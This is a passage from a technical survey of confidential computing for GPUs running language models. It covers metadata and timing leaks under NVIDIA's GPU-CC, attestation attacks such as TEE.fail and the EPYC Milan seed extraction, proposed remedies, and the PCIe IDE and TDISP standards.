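| Commands to the system processor | Commands, their settings and the replies | Message headers and queue positions, which it can also alter | Weakens confidentiality and may partly undermine integrity |
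| Memory transfers by the system processor | The data, in both directions | The time each transfer takes | Potential timing leak |
| Reports of memory faults | The reports | A pointer that moves after each fault | Low risk |
| Unified Memory | Memory-management commands and their progress signals | The queue and progress signals used during set-up | Exposes set-up details and partly undermines integrity |
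| Memory scrubbing | Nothing, but the commands carry signatures | The commands, and completion signals that it can alter | Needs stronger protection |
| CUDA | Probably weights, prompts, code and launch settings | Unknown | Unknown |

The driver manages the GPU by sending remote procedure calls to the system processor, which carries them out and returns the results. The calls and replies are held in two queues in memory that the host can read. The driver encrypts each call and the system processor encrypts each reply, but the addresses of the queues' pages, the current position in each queue and a header on every message remain in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number and the number of slots the message fills.

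Gu and colleagues labeled the calls in their log using the codes for 1,588 types of command, which they extracted from NVIDIA's software development kit. A host can't do this because it sees only encrypted commands, but it can sometimes guess a command's type from the message's length. The researchers write that length identifies the type with high accuracy when a message fills more than one slot, presumably because few commands are that long. They give no figure for the accuracy.

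The host can also change the queue positions, which mark what each side should read next. The researchers say this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they do not describe an experiment in which they did so. If the system processor checks each message against its own count, as the copy engines do, it would reject a repeated or reordered command. The host could still hold commands back, but it can stop the job anyway.

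Under GPU-CC, the driver cannot reach protected GPU memory through a BAR window, so the system processor also moves small amounts of data for it. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times because the fixed overhead of the call took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed the calls might be able to tell large transfers from small ones.

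This leak is modest because weights and prompts normally travel through the copy engines, not by this path. The researchers measured the times inside the VM, so the results show that the difference exists but not how clearly a host could measure it.

Gu and colleagues studied memory faults by writing a GPU program that deliberately used invalid addresses. The GPU's system processor encrypted a report of each fault, put it in a shared buffer and moved a pointer that the host can read through a BAR, so the host could count the faults but not learn what caused them. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

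That is reasonable for faults caused by programming errors, but Unified Memory also uses faults to fetch data. Its driver handles the faults and moves pages between the CPU and GPU, according to *PAGE404* (2026), a study of memory that the two processors share. A model that offloads weights this way could fault constantly, and the pointer might then reveal when the model needs more data. The researchers did not test such a program.

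Unified Memory's weak point is its set-up stage. The driver signs the commands that create the launch channels, but the queue holding them is unprotected. A hostile host could point the security processor at forged commands, but the processor should reject them because the host cannot produce a valid signature. Once the launch channels are running, both their commands and their progress signals are encrypted.

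Scrubbing means overwriting GPU memory with zeros before reusing it. The driver divides a large block into chunks and sends the security processor a signed command to erase each one. The host can read these commands, so it may learn how much memory the VM frees and when, but it can't change them without invalidating the signature. The security processor can't encrypt data, so the signals it sends back to report completion are unprotected.

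A host that forged a completion signal might cause the driver to treat GPU memory as erased when it was not. The leftover data could then become available to another program in the same VM, but not to the host, because the memory stays behind the GPU's firewall and the GPU wipes it before releasing the card. Gu and colleagues warn that a host could manipulate the signals, but they do not report trying it.

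The researchers could say least about CUDA, which handles the weights and prompts, because most of its work happens in closed-source software. They call their account of how CUDA protects this data "reasoned speculation". They found no flaw in this data path, but did not establish that it is secure.

### Proposed fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They mainly recommend encrypting that context, including the message headers, the queue positions and the details of the set-up channel. For the timing leak, they suggest adding random delays or making every call take the same time, which would slow short calls to match long ones.

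The scrubbing signals may be harder to protect. A software update could encrypt the commands going to the security processor, but the signals coming back would have to pass through a part of the GPU that can encrypt them. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain why the security processor cannot encrypt them itself.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. No public reply from NVIDIA has been found so far. Older drivers signed the scrubbing commands with a key that they also used for other work. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for scrubbing, but the paper does not say whether the report prompted this change. One of the new keys is for encryption and was still unused, so NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the scrubbing commands later.

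### What size and timing could reveal about inference

AES-GCM produces ciphertext as long as the data, plus a short tag. The 1,000-token prompt from the earlier example would therefore become about 4 KB of ciphertext. A host that could pick out this transfer could estimate the prompt's length, unless the software padded the prompt or combined it with other users' prompts.

The host may also be able to infer the length of an answer. A language model usually produces one token per pass, and the GPU has to transfer that token to the VM before the software there can send it to the user. A host could count these small transfers, and 300 of them would suggest an answer of about 300 tokens. The volume of data transferred while the model loads would indicate the model's size, which might be enough to identify a well-known model.

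*NetEcho* (2025) describes a related leak in encrypted network traffic. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time. An observer can subtract the fixed overhead from each packet's length to find how many characters it carries, which narrows down the possible words. This would not work on the PCIe link, where a long word and a short one can each be sent as a single four-byte number. But the host kernel normally also carries the VM's network traffic, so it could combine the two sources.

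Reconstructing the model's architecture would be harder than in the DeepSniffer study, because the host cannot observe an H100's memory traffic or, under GPU-CC, its performance counters. The host could still record when the VM sends work to the GPU, but CUDA may submit many routines together, which would make it harder to tell where one layer ends and the next begins.

NVIDIA does not claim that its protection prevents leaks of this kind. *PipeLLM* (2024), which presents a system that speeds up GPU-CC by encrypting data before the program asks for it, describes side channels as a limitation of NVIDIA's design and acknowledges that its own method adds new ones. The software has to predict what the model will need in order to encrypt it in advance, so an attacker might learn something from the predictions.

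No experiment found so far has measured what a host can infer about a language model from the size and timing of its PCIe traffic under GPU-CC. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists leakage while a model generates text as an open research problem. The examples above are therefore predictions based on how the system works, and their accuracy on a busy server is unknown.

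### Timing attacks without kernel access

Programs without kernel access can learn about GPU traffic on the same machine by measuring how much it delays their own. *LockedDown*, by Side, Yao and Zhang, did this using only ordinary CUDA functions. Copying data from ordinary memory to a Quadro RTX 6000 used about 30% of the PCIe link's capacity, too little to produce steady delays. Copying from locked memory, which any CUDA program can request, used more than 77%, enough for a program to detect another program's traffic by timing its own transfers.

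The researchers used these delays to build a covert channel, which lets two cooperating programs communicate across a barrier meant to separate them. The programs ran in separate VMs that shared a GPU, and the channel carried up to 90 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key would take about 3 milliseconds, and sending the 16 GB model from the earlier examples would take more than two weeks. The sending program must already have access to the data.

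In their other attack, which did not need a cooperating program, Side and colleagues identified the web page a user was visiting. Browsers use the GPU to draw pages, and different pages produce different patterns of traffic. The attack was up to 95.2% accurate in ordinary browsers and up to 90.6% accurate in Tor, a browser designed for anonymity.

They also questioned how often the Invisible Probe attack, which used a network card to congest shared lanes, would work in practice, because a GPU usually has its own lanes to the CPU and does not compete with a network card. This objection is fair for desktop computers, but many servers built for large AI models put GPUs and fast network cards behind the same switch.

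Both attacks in *LockedDown* require the attacker and the victim to share a GPU. When a confidential VM has a GPU to itself, as in the IBM and Ohio State tests, the attacker would have to be inside the VM. Separate GPUs do not rule out a timing attack, though, because they may share the host's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a program on one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in system memory. The reads slowed down when another GPU was writing to memory attached to the same memory controller.

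The victim was a language model that kept some of its weights in system memory. It wrote to that memory the whole time it was generating an answer, so the length of the slowdown indicated the length of the answer. The rank correlation between estimated and actual lengths reached 0.99, where 1 means the attacker ordered all the answers correctly by length. The five models tested had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

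The correlation of 0.99 applies only when the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended and the researchers had fixed the answer lengths in advance. In tests of three larger models, the full attack worked in six of nine runs. When the model's output determined where an answer ended, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The method also failed when requests were a second or less apart, which would be normal on a busy server.

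Song and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. On the smallest model they achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.955, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a 14-billion-parameter model they achieved 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and the third run failed. The attack did not work on Mistral-7B, which usually answered the prompts at full length instead of refusing them.

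A widely used serving system, vLLM with the LMCache add-on, revealed nothing in four tests. It wrote to system memory in short bursts, but the attack needed sustained writes above about 2 GB/s. Putting the two GPUs' data on separate memory controllers also removed almost all of the signal, reducing the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3.

*PAGE404* describes a faster channel on NVIDIA's GH200, which connects the CPU and GPU by NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. The GH200 automatically moves frequently used pages to GPU memory, causing delays that another customer on the same GPU can measure. Two cooperating programs could exchange 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, despite partitions meant to isolate them. A spy could also estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

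There is no known published test of these attacks on a GPU running GPU-CC. Song and colleagues' method might not work there, because its signal depended on how many different memory pages the victim's GPU wrote to and disappeared when transfers went through a bounce buffer. GPU-CC sends all its transfers through such a buffer, though the result might depend on the buffer's size. A hostile host kernel doesn't need these indirect measurements because it can watch the bounce buffer itself.

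### What happens if the confidential VM fails

GPU-CC depends on the CPU to keep the VM's memory private, because that memory holds the session keys. An attacker who can read it can take the keys without finding any flaw in the GPU or in AES-GCM.

The attacker would also find prompts and answers there in plaintext. The keys could expose earlier traffic too, because a host can save ciphertext from the staging buffer from the moment a session starts. If it obtained the keys hours later, it could decrypt the weights that the VM loaded at the beginning, unless the driver had since replaced the keys. An attacker with current keys might also be able to send the GPU forged commands. Gu and colleagues therefore treat a break of the VM as a break of GPU-CC.

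CPU makers' guarantees have limits. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a hypervisor beneath an SEV-SNP VM still chooses which physical memory the VM uses and can pause or interrupt the VM at any time. It can also observe the timing of the VM's operations. AMD has added defences against several side channels, but it does not promise that SEV-SNP prevents side-channel attacks in general. Flaws in AMD's security firmware could also break the protection.

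A host can exploit such a gap on Intel's TDX with a recent attack called TDXRay. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *OTRO* that it reconstructed users' prompts with more than 90% similarity to the original text while the VM's memory remained encrypted. The attack did not extract the GPU's session keys. It targeted the tokenizer, the software in the VM that turns text into tokens before anything goes to the GPU.

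A tokenizer splits each word into characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces, looking up each possible merge in a table. The sequence of lookups depends on the text. An attacker who controls the host cannot read the table, but can detect which small block of memory the VM is using by controlling the VM's memory mappings and observing the CPU's cache. The attacker first submits known prompts to learn where the table's entries are. The entries stay in place until the program restarts, so the attacker can then reconstruct a user's text from the lookups.

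GPU-CC can't prevent this, because the leak happens before the driver encrypts the prompt for the GPU. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its lookups from the host, but Lee and colleagues found that it ran more than 600 times slower there. Another defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles data and adds dummy accesses so that the lookup pattern no longer depends on the text. A standard version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower.

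*OTRO* reduces this overhead by keeping several shuffled copies of the tables, so it can reshuffle one while using another. It also processes long prompts in pieces, with the GPU working on one piece while the CPU tokenizes the next. On a TDX server with an H100, at realistic prompt lengths, it added no measurable delay before the first output token for most of the models tested. The host can still see how long the prompt is.

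Like the tokenizer's memory use, the model's can depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (2026) targets serving systems that save work by using only part of a model for each token. It describes how a host can observe which memory pages a confidential VM uses and which blocks it reads from storage. If the choice of weights depends on the token, these observations can reveal the token even when the weights are encrypted.

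## Attestation messages and the borrowed GPU report

Customers who rent a confidential VM rely on attestation reports to learn whether the VM and its GPU are genuine. These reports also pass through the host. A hostile host kernel gains little by reading them, because they are signed but contain no secrets, and much more by getting a customer to accept a report that is false, out of date or from a different machine. In the TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, researchers passed off a report from another computer's GPU as their own.

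### How a verifier checks a GPU

NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it produces at startup from a built-in secret and measurements of its early firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short value calculated from a piece of firmware or a setting. Changing the early firmware changes its hash, and therefore the attestation key.

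A verifier running inside the confidential VM then checks the GPU in six steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies one for the attestation key and one for the identity key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which link the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and checks the signatures along the chain.
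3. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The GPU returns a report that includes the nonce and is signed with the attestation key.
5. It checks the signature and the nonce. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
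6. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and compares them with the measurements.

If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work.

The comparison in the last step may not exclude old firmware. The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to choose the reference values, so a version with a known flaw could match its own reference values. A customer who wants to exclude that version should set a minimum version, unless NVIDIA has already revoked the reference file.

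The revocation check also depends on a network connection that the host may control. The host could block NVIDIA's answer, so the verifier should reject the GPU if no answer arrives. The host could also resend an old answer from before NVIDIA revoked a certificate. A nonce prevents this too. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting attestation results, includes an optional entry for whether the nonce in the revocation service's answer matched.

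### Reading, altering, replaying and relaying

A host that reads a GPU's attestation messages learns the card's identity, its firmware versions and the hashes of its components. An intruder could use the version numbers to look for known flaws, but the host's operator can get this information anyway. Nertney recommends that the host attest its hardware before assigning any of it to a VM. The messages do not contain the identity key, the attestation key or the keys that protect customers' data.

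The other things a host might do with a report need different checks.

| What the host does | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | Notes the firmware version | Nothing, but the report contains no secrets |
| Alters the report | Changes a hash to hide old firmware | The signature |
| Replays the report | Sends one that it saved before changing the GPU's settings | The nonce |
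| Relays the report | Forwards the new nonce to a different GPU and returns that GPU's report | A link between the report and the VM that will use the GPU |

Relaying is the hardest to detect because the report is genuine. A real GPU signed it, the nonce is correct and the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. The verifier learns that a suitable GPU somewhere answered the challenge, but not that the customer's data will go to that GPU.

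A related mistake is to accept a report made for another purpose. Kostal and colleagues note that a GPU can also attest to the systems that manage a data centre's hardware. Their draft records the purpose of each check so that a customer's software can reject a result meant for another use.

The SPDM key exchange, which gives the VM and the GPU their session keys, faces the same four threats. Reading the exchange does not help the host, because the public values do not reveal the shared secret. If the host substitutes its own public value, the VM can detect the change, because SPDM requires the GPU to sign a digest of the exchange. Replaying an old reply also fails, because the VM chooses a new secret number for each session, so the old signature does not cover the new public value.

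The host can still relay the whole exchange to another genuine GPU. The VM would then share keys with that GPU, and the host would have to forward all the encrypted traffic without being able to read it. Relaying the key exchange is therefore much less useful to an attacker than relaying a report alone.

This protection works only if the session and the report come from the same GPU. Nertney describes the key exchange and the attestation report as two parts of setting up one secure session, and NVIDIA's driver inside the VM handles both. A remote customer cannot watch the driver do this, so the customer first has to check the CPU's attestation report to establish that the VM is genuine and running the expected software. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the GPU's report loses most of its value.

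### TEE.fail: a real report from the wrong computer

On a server with Intel's TDX, the CPU's report depends on a chain of keys that leads back to Intel. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, explain that a small Intel-signed program holds a key specific to the machine and uses it to certify the key that signs reports about VMs. Anyone who obtains the machine's key can certify their own signing key and use it to sign false reports.

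Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe their TEE.fail attack in *Poster*. They placed an interposer between a server's CPU and its memory and recovered the machine's key from patterns in the encrypted traffic. The patterns were visible because the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 in earlier research. The attack also required control of the host's operating system.

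The server the researchers attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer checking for missing security updates would have found nothing wrong. With the stolen key, they could sign a report describing any confidential VM they liked, using a computer that had no such VM.

They then tested dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX VMs. (Phala is also behind the Blackwell benchmarks described earlier.) They broke the security of two applications that used dstack, one for hosting Jupyter notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection.

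In outline, an attacker can combine the two reports like this:

1. The attacker runs the service as ordinary software, which the host can read.
2. A customer asks for proof that the service is in a confidential VM with a confidential GPU.
3. The attacker uses the stolen key to forge a CPU report describing the VM that the customer expects.
4. The attacker forwards the GPU challenge to a genuine GPU in another computer and returns its report.
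5. The customer finds that both reports are valid and sends prompts or other data to the service.

The researchers did not have to break the GPU's signature or its encryption. The borrowed GPU might never receive any of the customer's data.

The attack worked because nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular confidential VM. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains measurements and data identifying the GPU's driver and firmware, but these would be the same for any properly configured GPU of the same type. The certificates identify the individual card, but a customer usually doesn't know which card to expect. The nonce shows that the report is new, but not where the GPU is.

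A TDX report has 64 bytes for data chosen by the VM. A genuine VM could use this space for a hash of its GPU's certificate, which would show the customer which GPU the VM had checked. But an attacker with a stolen CPU key can forge a report containing any hash, so the GPU's report would also have to identify the VM, for example by including a hash of a public key that the VM created for the session. A report borrowed from a GPU in someone else's VM would then contain the wrong hash.

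Linking the CPU and GPU reports in both directions would not keep the data secret if an attacker had stolen the CPU's key. The attacker could attach a genuine GPU to unprotected software posing as a confidential VM, and read the prompts before the software encrypted them for the GPU. The GPU could require a CPU report before agreeing keys, but the attacker could forge that as well. Binding the reports would force the attacker to run the job on a real confidential GPU, but it would not replace a trustworthy CPU report.

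Binding is still useful because an attacker can relay a GPU's report without stealing a key. A dishonest service operator could use a borrowed report to deceive a customer who checks only the GPU's report, without ever using an interposer.

### The vendors' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Intel had already classed such physical attacks as out of scope, and still does. AMD also considers them out of scope and therefore plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

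The results on AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from encryption software inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Zen 5 processors can hide a VM's ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, but this did not prevent the extraction because the interposer read the ciphertext on its way to memory. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's TDX keeps its attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can expose them.

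These replies leave a gap in the protection that GPU customers might expect. NVIDIA's threat model includes interposers on the memory bus, but NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to protect system memory, and the CPU makers' threat models exclude this attack. Customers therefore have good protection against an interposer on the PCIe link but much weaker protection against one on the memory bus.

Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how its current CPUs encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Future hardware could prevent it by encrypting the same data differently each time, as an older version of Intel's SGX did on consumer processors. But that version protected at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version can protect 1 TB.

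### Progress on joint attestation

Companies have made more progress on checking the CPU and GPU together. Intel (2026) says its Trust Authority service can attest a confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs in one workflow, with support for the H100 and B200. This makes customers less likely to forget one of the checks, but it does not by itself prove that both reports came from the same machine.

Kostal and colleagues, engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, address that question in a draft dated 19 July 2026, which covers TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their design combines the results for the CPU, the guest's software and the GPUs into one token, a signed file that a customer's software can check. The customer should release secrets only if every component is trusted and bound to the others.

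The token has an optional entry for whether all the components are "provably bound", which can be true, false or unknown. The draft mainly defines how to report the result of a check, and actual binding still depends on the evidence from the hardware. The token can also record that the components used the same nonce, but this would not stop a relay, because an attacker can forward one nonce to two machines.

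The draft assumes that the VM's hardware stays the same after setup. If someone attaches another GPU, the system must block it or repeat the attestation. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, so its trust model does not cover a large language model split across GPUs that exchange intermediate results that way. The draft is a work in progress and will expire in January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

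### EPYC Milan: an attack without an interposer

A guarded data centre is not always enough to protect attestation keys, although Intel and AMD's position on TEE.fail might suggest that it is. Shen and Qin, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation reports using only software. The attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors to support SEV-SNP.

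AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Each chip contains a root seed, from which its secure processor derives the key that signs reports. (The secure processor is a small processor, separate from the main CPU cores, that manages confidential VMs.) It starts with the root seed and repeatedly applies a hash function *H*, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse:

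*s*₂₅₅ = root seed

*s*ₙ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ₙ)

Firmware with security version *n* receives a value derived from *s*ₙ. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can calculate the values for version 9 and earlier, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the value for version 11. A verifier can therefore tell whether a report comes from up-to-date firmware. AMD repeats this process for the secure processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode.

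The design fails if an attacker gets the root seed, because every other value is derived from it. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a firmware-decryption flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with few technical details. They then obtained the seed through a weakness in the chip's fuses, the one-time switches that store permanent data. AMD had protected the critical fuses against reading but not properly against writing.

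The attacker needs administrative control of the host and the ability to change the motherboard's firmware. Control of the host kernel may not be enough, but an attacker can often install firmware remotely through the server's baseboard management controller. A cloud administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could meet both conditions without opening the server.

Shen and Qin tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors with one model of motherboard and do not claim that it works on later generations. Gu and colleagues' H100 server had processors from the next generation, so Shen and Qin's result does not show that every AMD server with a confidential GPU is vulnerable.

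The researchers reported the first part of the attack to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD confirmed it, asked them to keep it secret until 12 May and issued a security notice. The researchers reported the second part on 8 April.

A stolen root seed remains useful after a firmware update, because the seed does not change and also produces the keys for later versions. AMD could revoke the certificates of chips known to be compromised, or customers could refuse reports from Milan processors. Until then, an attacker could presumably pair a forged Milan report with a borrowed GPU report, as in TEE.fail, though Shen and Qin tested only the CPU.

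### Proving who controls the machine

An ordinary attestation report does not reveal where a server is. Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, notes that the report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. Several groups have proposed that reports come with evidence that a trusted organisation physically controls the server. Some of this work predates the disclosure of TEE.fail.

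Rezabek and colleagues, some of them at Flashbots, published one such design. It gives the customer a "Proof of Cloud", which combines the CPU's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records and signs measurements of the software a machine has started. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, and a server on an attacker's own premises would not have this certificate.

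The attacker might try to combine a report from the garage with TPM evidence from a real cloud server. To prevent this, software inside the VM links the two pieces of evidence, and the verifier checks that their measurements agree. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that the link stops such combinations even if the host's software is malicious. The verifier must still trust the provider's certificates and physical security.

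The design has two versions. The first is for managed cloud VMs, where the TPM is usually virtual and a compromised host may be able to undermine it. The customer would then have only the ordinary protection of a confidential VM. The second, stronger version is for customers who rent a whole physical server, and it also checks the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype of this version with TDX on Google Cloud. SEV-SNP currently lacks the measurements of running software that the design needs, so the design is not yet a solution to the Milan attack.

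Customers have to trust Intel for the CPU's report, and trust the cloud provider to issue correct certificates and keep attackers away from the server. In a follow-up, Rezabek (2026) stresses that customers do not have to trust the provider to keep secret anything its software can see. The argument for trusting the provider with the hardware is that, if caught tampering, it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but a dishonest employee with access to the server may have different incentives.

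TEE Anchor is simpler. Every CPU that supports confidential computing has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the certificates that come with it. The organisation that runs the server signs a certificate containing this identifier. The verifier does the usual attestation and then checks that the CPU's identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

This would stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a server at home. Intel's certificate links the stolen key to that server's CPU, and no trusted organisation has signed a certificate for it. Copying a cloud provider's public certificate would not help the attacker, because it contains a different identifier.

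On a TDX server, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds. Sakurai compares this with roughly 300 milliseconds to get signed evidence from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. TEE Anchor also works with SEV-SNP and, in emulation, with Arm's equivalent. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

With TEE Anchor, the customer trusts the CPU maker and the organisation that signed the certificate. Any organisation can sign certificates for its own servers, so the customer has to decide which organisations to trust. The organisation must also guard its servers and revoke their certificates before selling or discarding them. Sakurai excludes hardware tampered with before delivery and attackers who can physically reach an organisation's servers.

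A third approach, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, shares this responsibility among several organisations. Its members keep a public record of CPUs and their locations, and add new CPUs by majority vote. Sakurai describes the alliance's checks as costly because they can involve visiting the server or attaching tamper-evident tags. Customers depend less on a single company but have to trust the group's inspections and votes.

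| Remedy | What it adds | Whom the customer trusts besides the CPU maker |
|---|---|---|
| Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud | TPM evidence that links the VM to a provider's server | The cloud provider |
| TEE Anchor | A signed certificate for the server's CPU | The organisation that runs the server |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A shared record of where each CPU is | The alliance's members |

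The Milan attack exposes a weakness in relying on location. An attacker who broke into a cloud server remotely could steal the root seed of a CPU for which the provider had already signed a TEE Anchor certificate. Reports forged with that seed would contain an approved identifier and pass the check wherever the attacker used them. The provider could revoke the certificate, but only after discovering the break-in.

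AMD's own way of linking a report to a cloud provider has a similar problem. AMD can issue a provider a separate signing key to replace the one derived from the chip. According to Shen and Qin, the server receives this key through a channel protected by the chip's own key, so the new key is no more secure than the chip's root seed.

TEE Anchor and the design by Rezabek and colleagues cover the CPU and the VM, not the GPU. They can still help against a borrowed GPU report, because a genuine VM in a secure location can check its own GPU and set up an encrypted session with it. The customer has to confirm that the VM's software does this, rather than accept a separate GPU report from the service operator.

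## Encryption and device locking in the PCIe standard

Once attestation has shown a confidential VM that its GPU is genuine, GPU-CC uses software to encrypt the data they exchange and passes it through a staging buffer. The PCIe standard offers a more direct method. IDE encrypts packets in hardware at the ports on each end of a connection, and TDISP has a device lock its settings before it handles confidential data. Together they let a confidential VM give an approved GPU permission to read its private memory.

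### How IDE protects a packet

The CERT Coordination Center (2025), in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, explains that IDE uses AES-GCM, as GPU-CC does. It works between the transaction layer, the hardware that creates TLPs, and the data link layer, which carries them over the link. A packet of weights on its way to a GPU goes through these steps:

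1. The root port, the CPU's end of the connection, encrypts the data in the packet.
2. The root port calculates an authentication code.
3. It adds a prefix, a short plaintext label that identifies the keys it used.
4. The GPU's port reads the prefix, chooses the matching keys, checks the code and decrypts the data.

According to Cadence, which sells tools for testing chip designs, the prefix contains a stream number and a bit that identifies the current set of keys. A stream is a group of packets that the same two ports protect together. The ports can encrypt one stream and leave other traffic in plaintext, which avoids slowing down devices that handle nothing secret.

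IDE comes in two forms. Link IDE protects one hop, from one port to the next. A switch between the CPU and the GPU therefore decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next hop, so a compromised switch can read every packet. Selective IDE protects the whole path from the root port to the GPU. Only those two have the keys, so the switch forwards packets that it cannot decrypt.

Selective IDE must leave the routing information readable so that the switch can forward each packet. With either form of IDE, someone with an interposer can also read the prefix and observe the size and timing of the packets. That could support inference like that in DeepSniffer, but not the theft of weights in the Hermes attack.

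IDE does not protect data in system memory, so on an ordinary server the host kernel can still read it.

### Why encryption does not protect the device's settings

Even if the data starts in a confidential VM's private memory, which the host kernel cannot read, the kernel could still try to change how the GPU behaves. Its configuration commands go through the same root port as the VM's data, and encryption does not stop a hostile command from doing harm. The kernel could rewrite a BAR or change the IOMMU's mappings, as in the attacks that HIX was designed to resist.

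HIX locked the route at the root complex, while TDISP divides the work between the host and the device. Manocha (2025) describes TDISP as protecting the interfaces that control a device, whereas IDE protects only the data paths.

The device first needs a way to tell the VM's requests from the host's. *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (Wu, 2022) describes a "T bit" in the IDE prefix that marks a packet as part of the trusted exchange between a confidential VM and its device. Hardware at both ends uses the bit to decide what the packet may access. The host kernel can send the GPU ordinary requests, but they will not have this mark.

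TDISP then locks the settings of an "interface", which can be a whole device or a part that the host can assign separately. A security manager on the device controls the interface's state, and a second one on the host protects the VM. Intel (2025) describes the interface's four states in its architecture specification for TDX Connect, the version of this technology for TDX confidential VMs.

| State | What happens | Access to confidential data |
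|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host configures the interface | None, and the device rejects the VM's trusted memory requests |
| Locked | The device holds its configuration fixed while the VM checks it | None until the VM accepts the device |
| Running | The VM and the device work together | Both can reach the memory that the VM has approved |
| Error | The device has detected a changed setting or another security failure | The device must not expose the VM's data, and rejects its trusted memory requests |

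Locking freezes the configuration that the device reports to the VM, including the address ranges of its registers and memory. If the host rewrites a BAR after that, the report is no longer accurate and the interface goes into the error state, which only stops the job.

TDX Connect also protects settings at the CPU's end. Once the host turns the feature on for a section of the PCIe hardware, only the TDX module, Intel's trusted software for managing confidential VMs, can change certain security settings there. These include the root port's encryption and access-control settings and some of the IOMMU's registers. Without these restrictions, a hostile kernel could interfere with the connection at the CPU's end without changing the GPU's settings.

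To recover from an error, the VM can ask the host to detach the interface and lock it again. Intel lets device makers decide how a VM detects the error. It also warns that a VM should not rely on the host's report that a device has been detached, because the VM might then reuse a block of memory that the device can still read. The VM should instead query the TDX module for the interface's state.

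### Direct access to private memory

TDX Connect keeps the host kernel in charge of assigning devices, but requires the VM's consent before a device can reach its private memory. In Intel's design, this happens in six steps:

1. The host asks the TDX module to connect to the GPU. The module sets up an SPDM session and uses it to agree the IDE keys. The host carries the messages but cannot read the keys.
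2. The host gives the GPU to the VM as an ordinary, untrusted device.
3. The VM discovers that the GPU supports TDISP and asks the host to lock it. The host prepares the memory mappings, but they remain inactive.
4. The host passes the GPU's attestation data and configuration report to the VM. The VM checks them and sends their hashes to the TDX module, which compares them with the hashes it recorded earlier. The host therefore cannot alter the documents on the way.
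5. If the VM accepts the GPU, it approves the mappings and they become active.
6. The VM asks for the GPU to start, and the interface enters the running state.

The host can save the attestation data from the first step and give it to several VMs in turn, so the data may be old. A VM that needs current measurements can send a nonce and ask for new ones.

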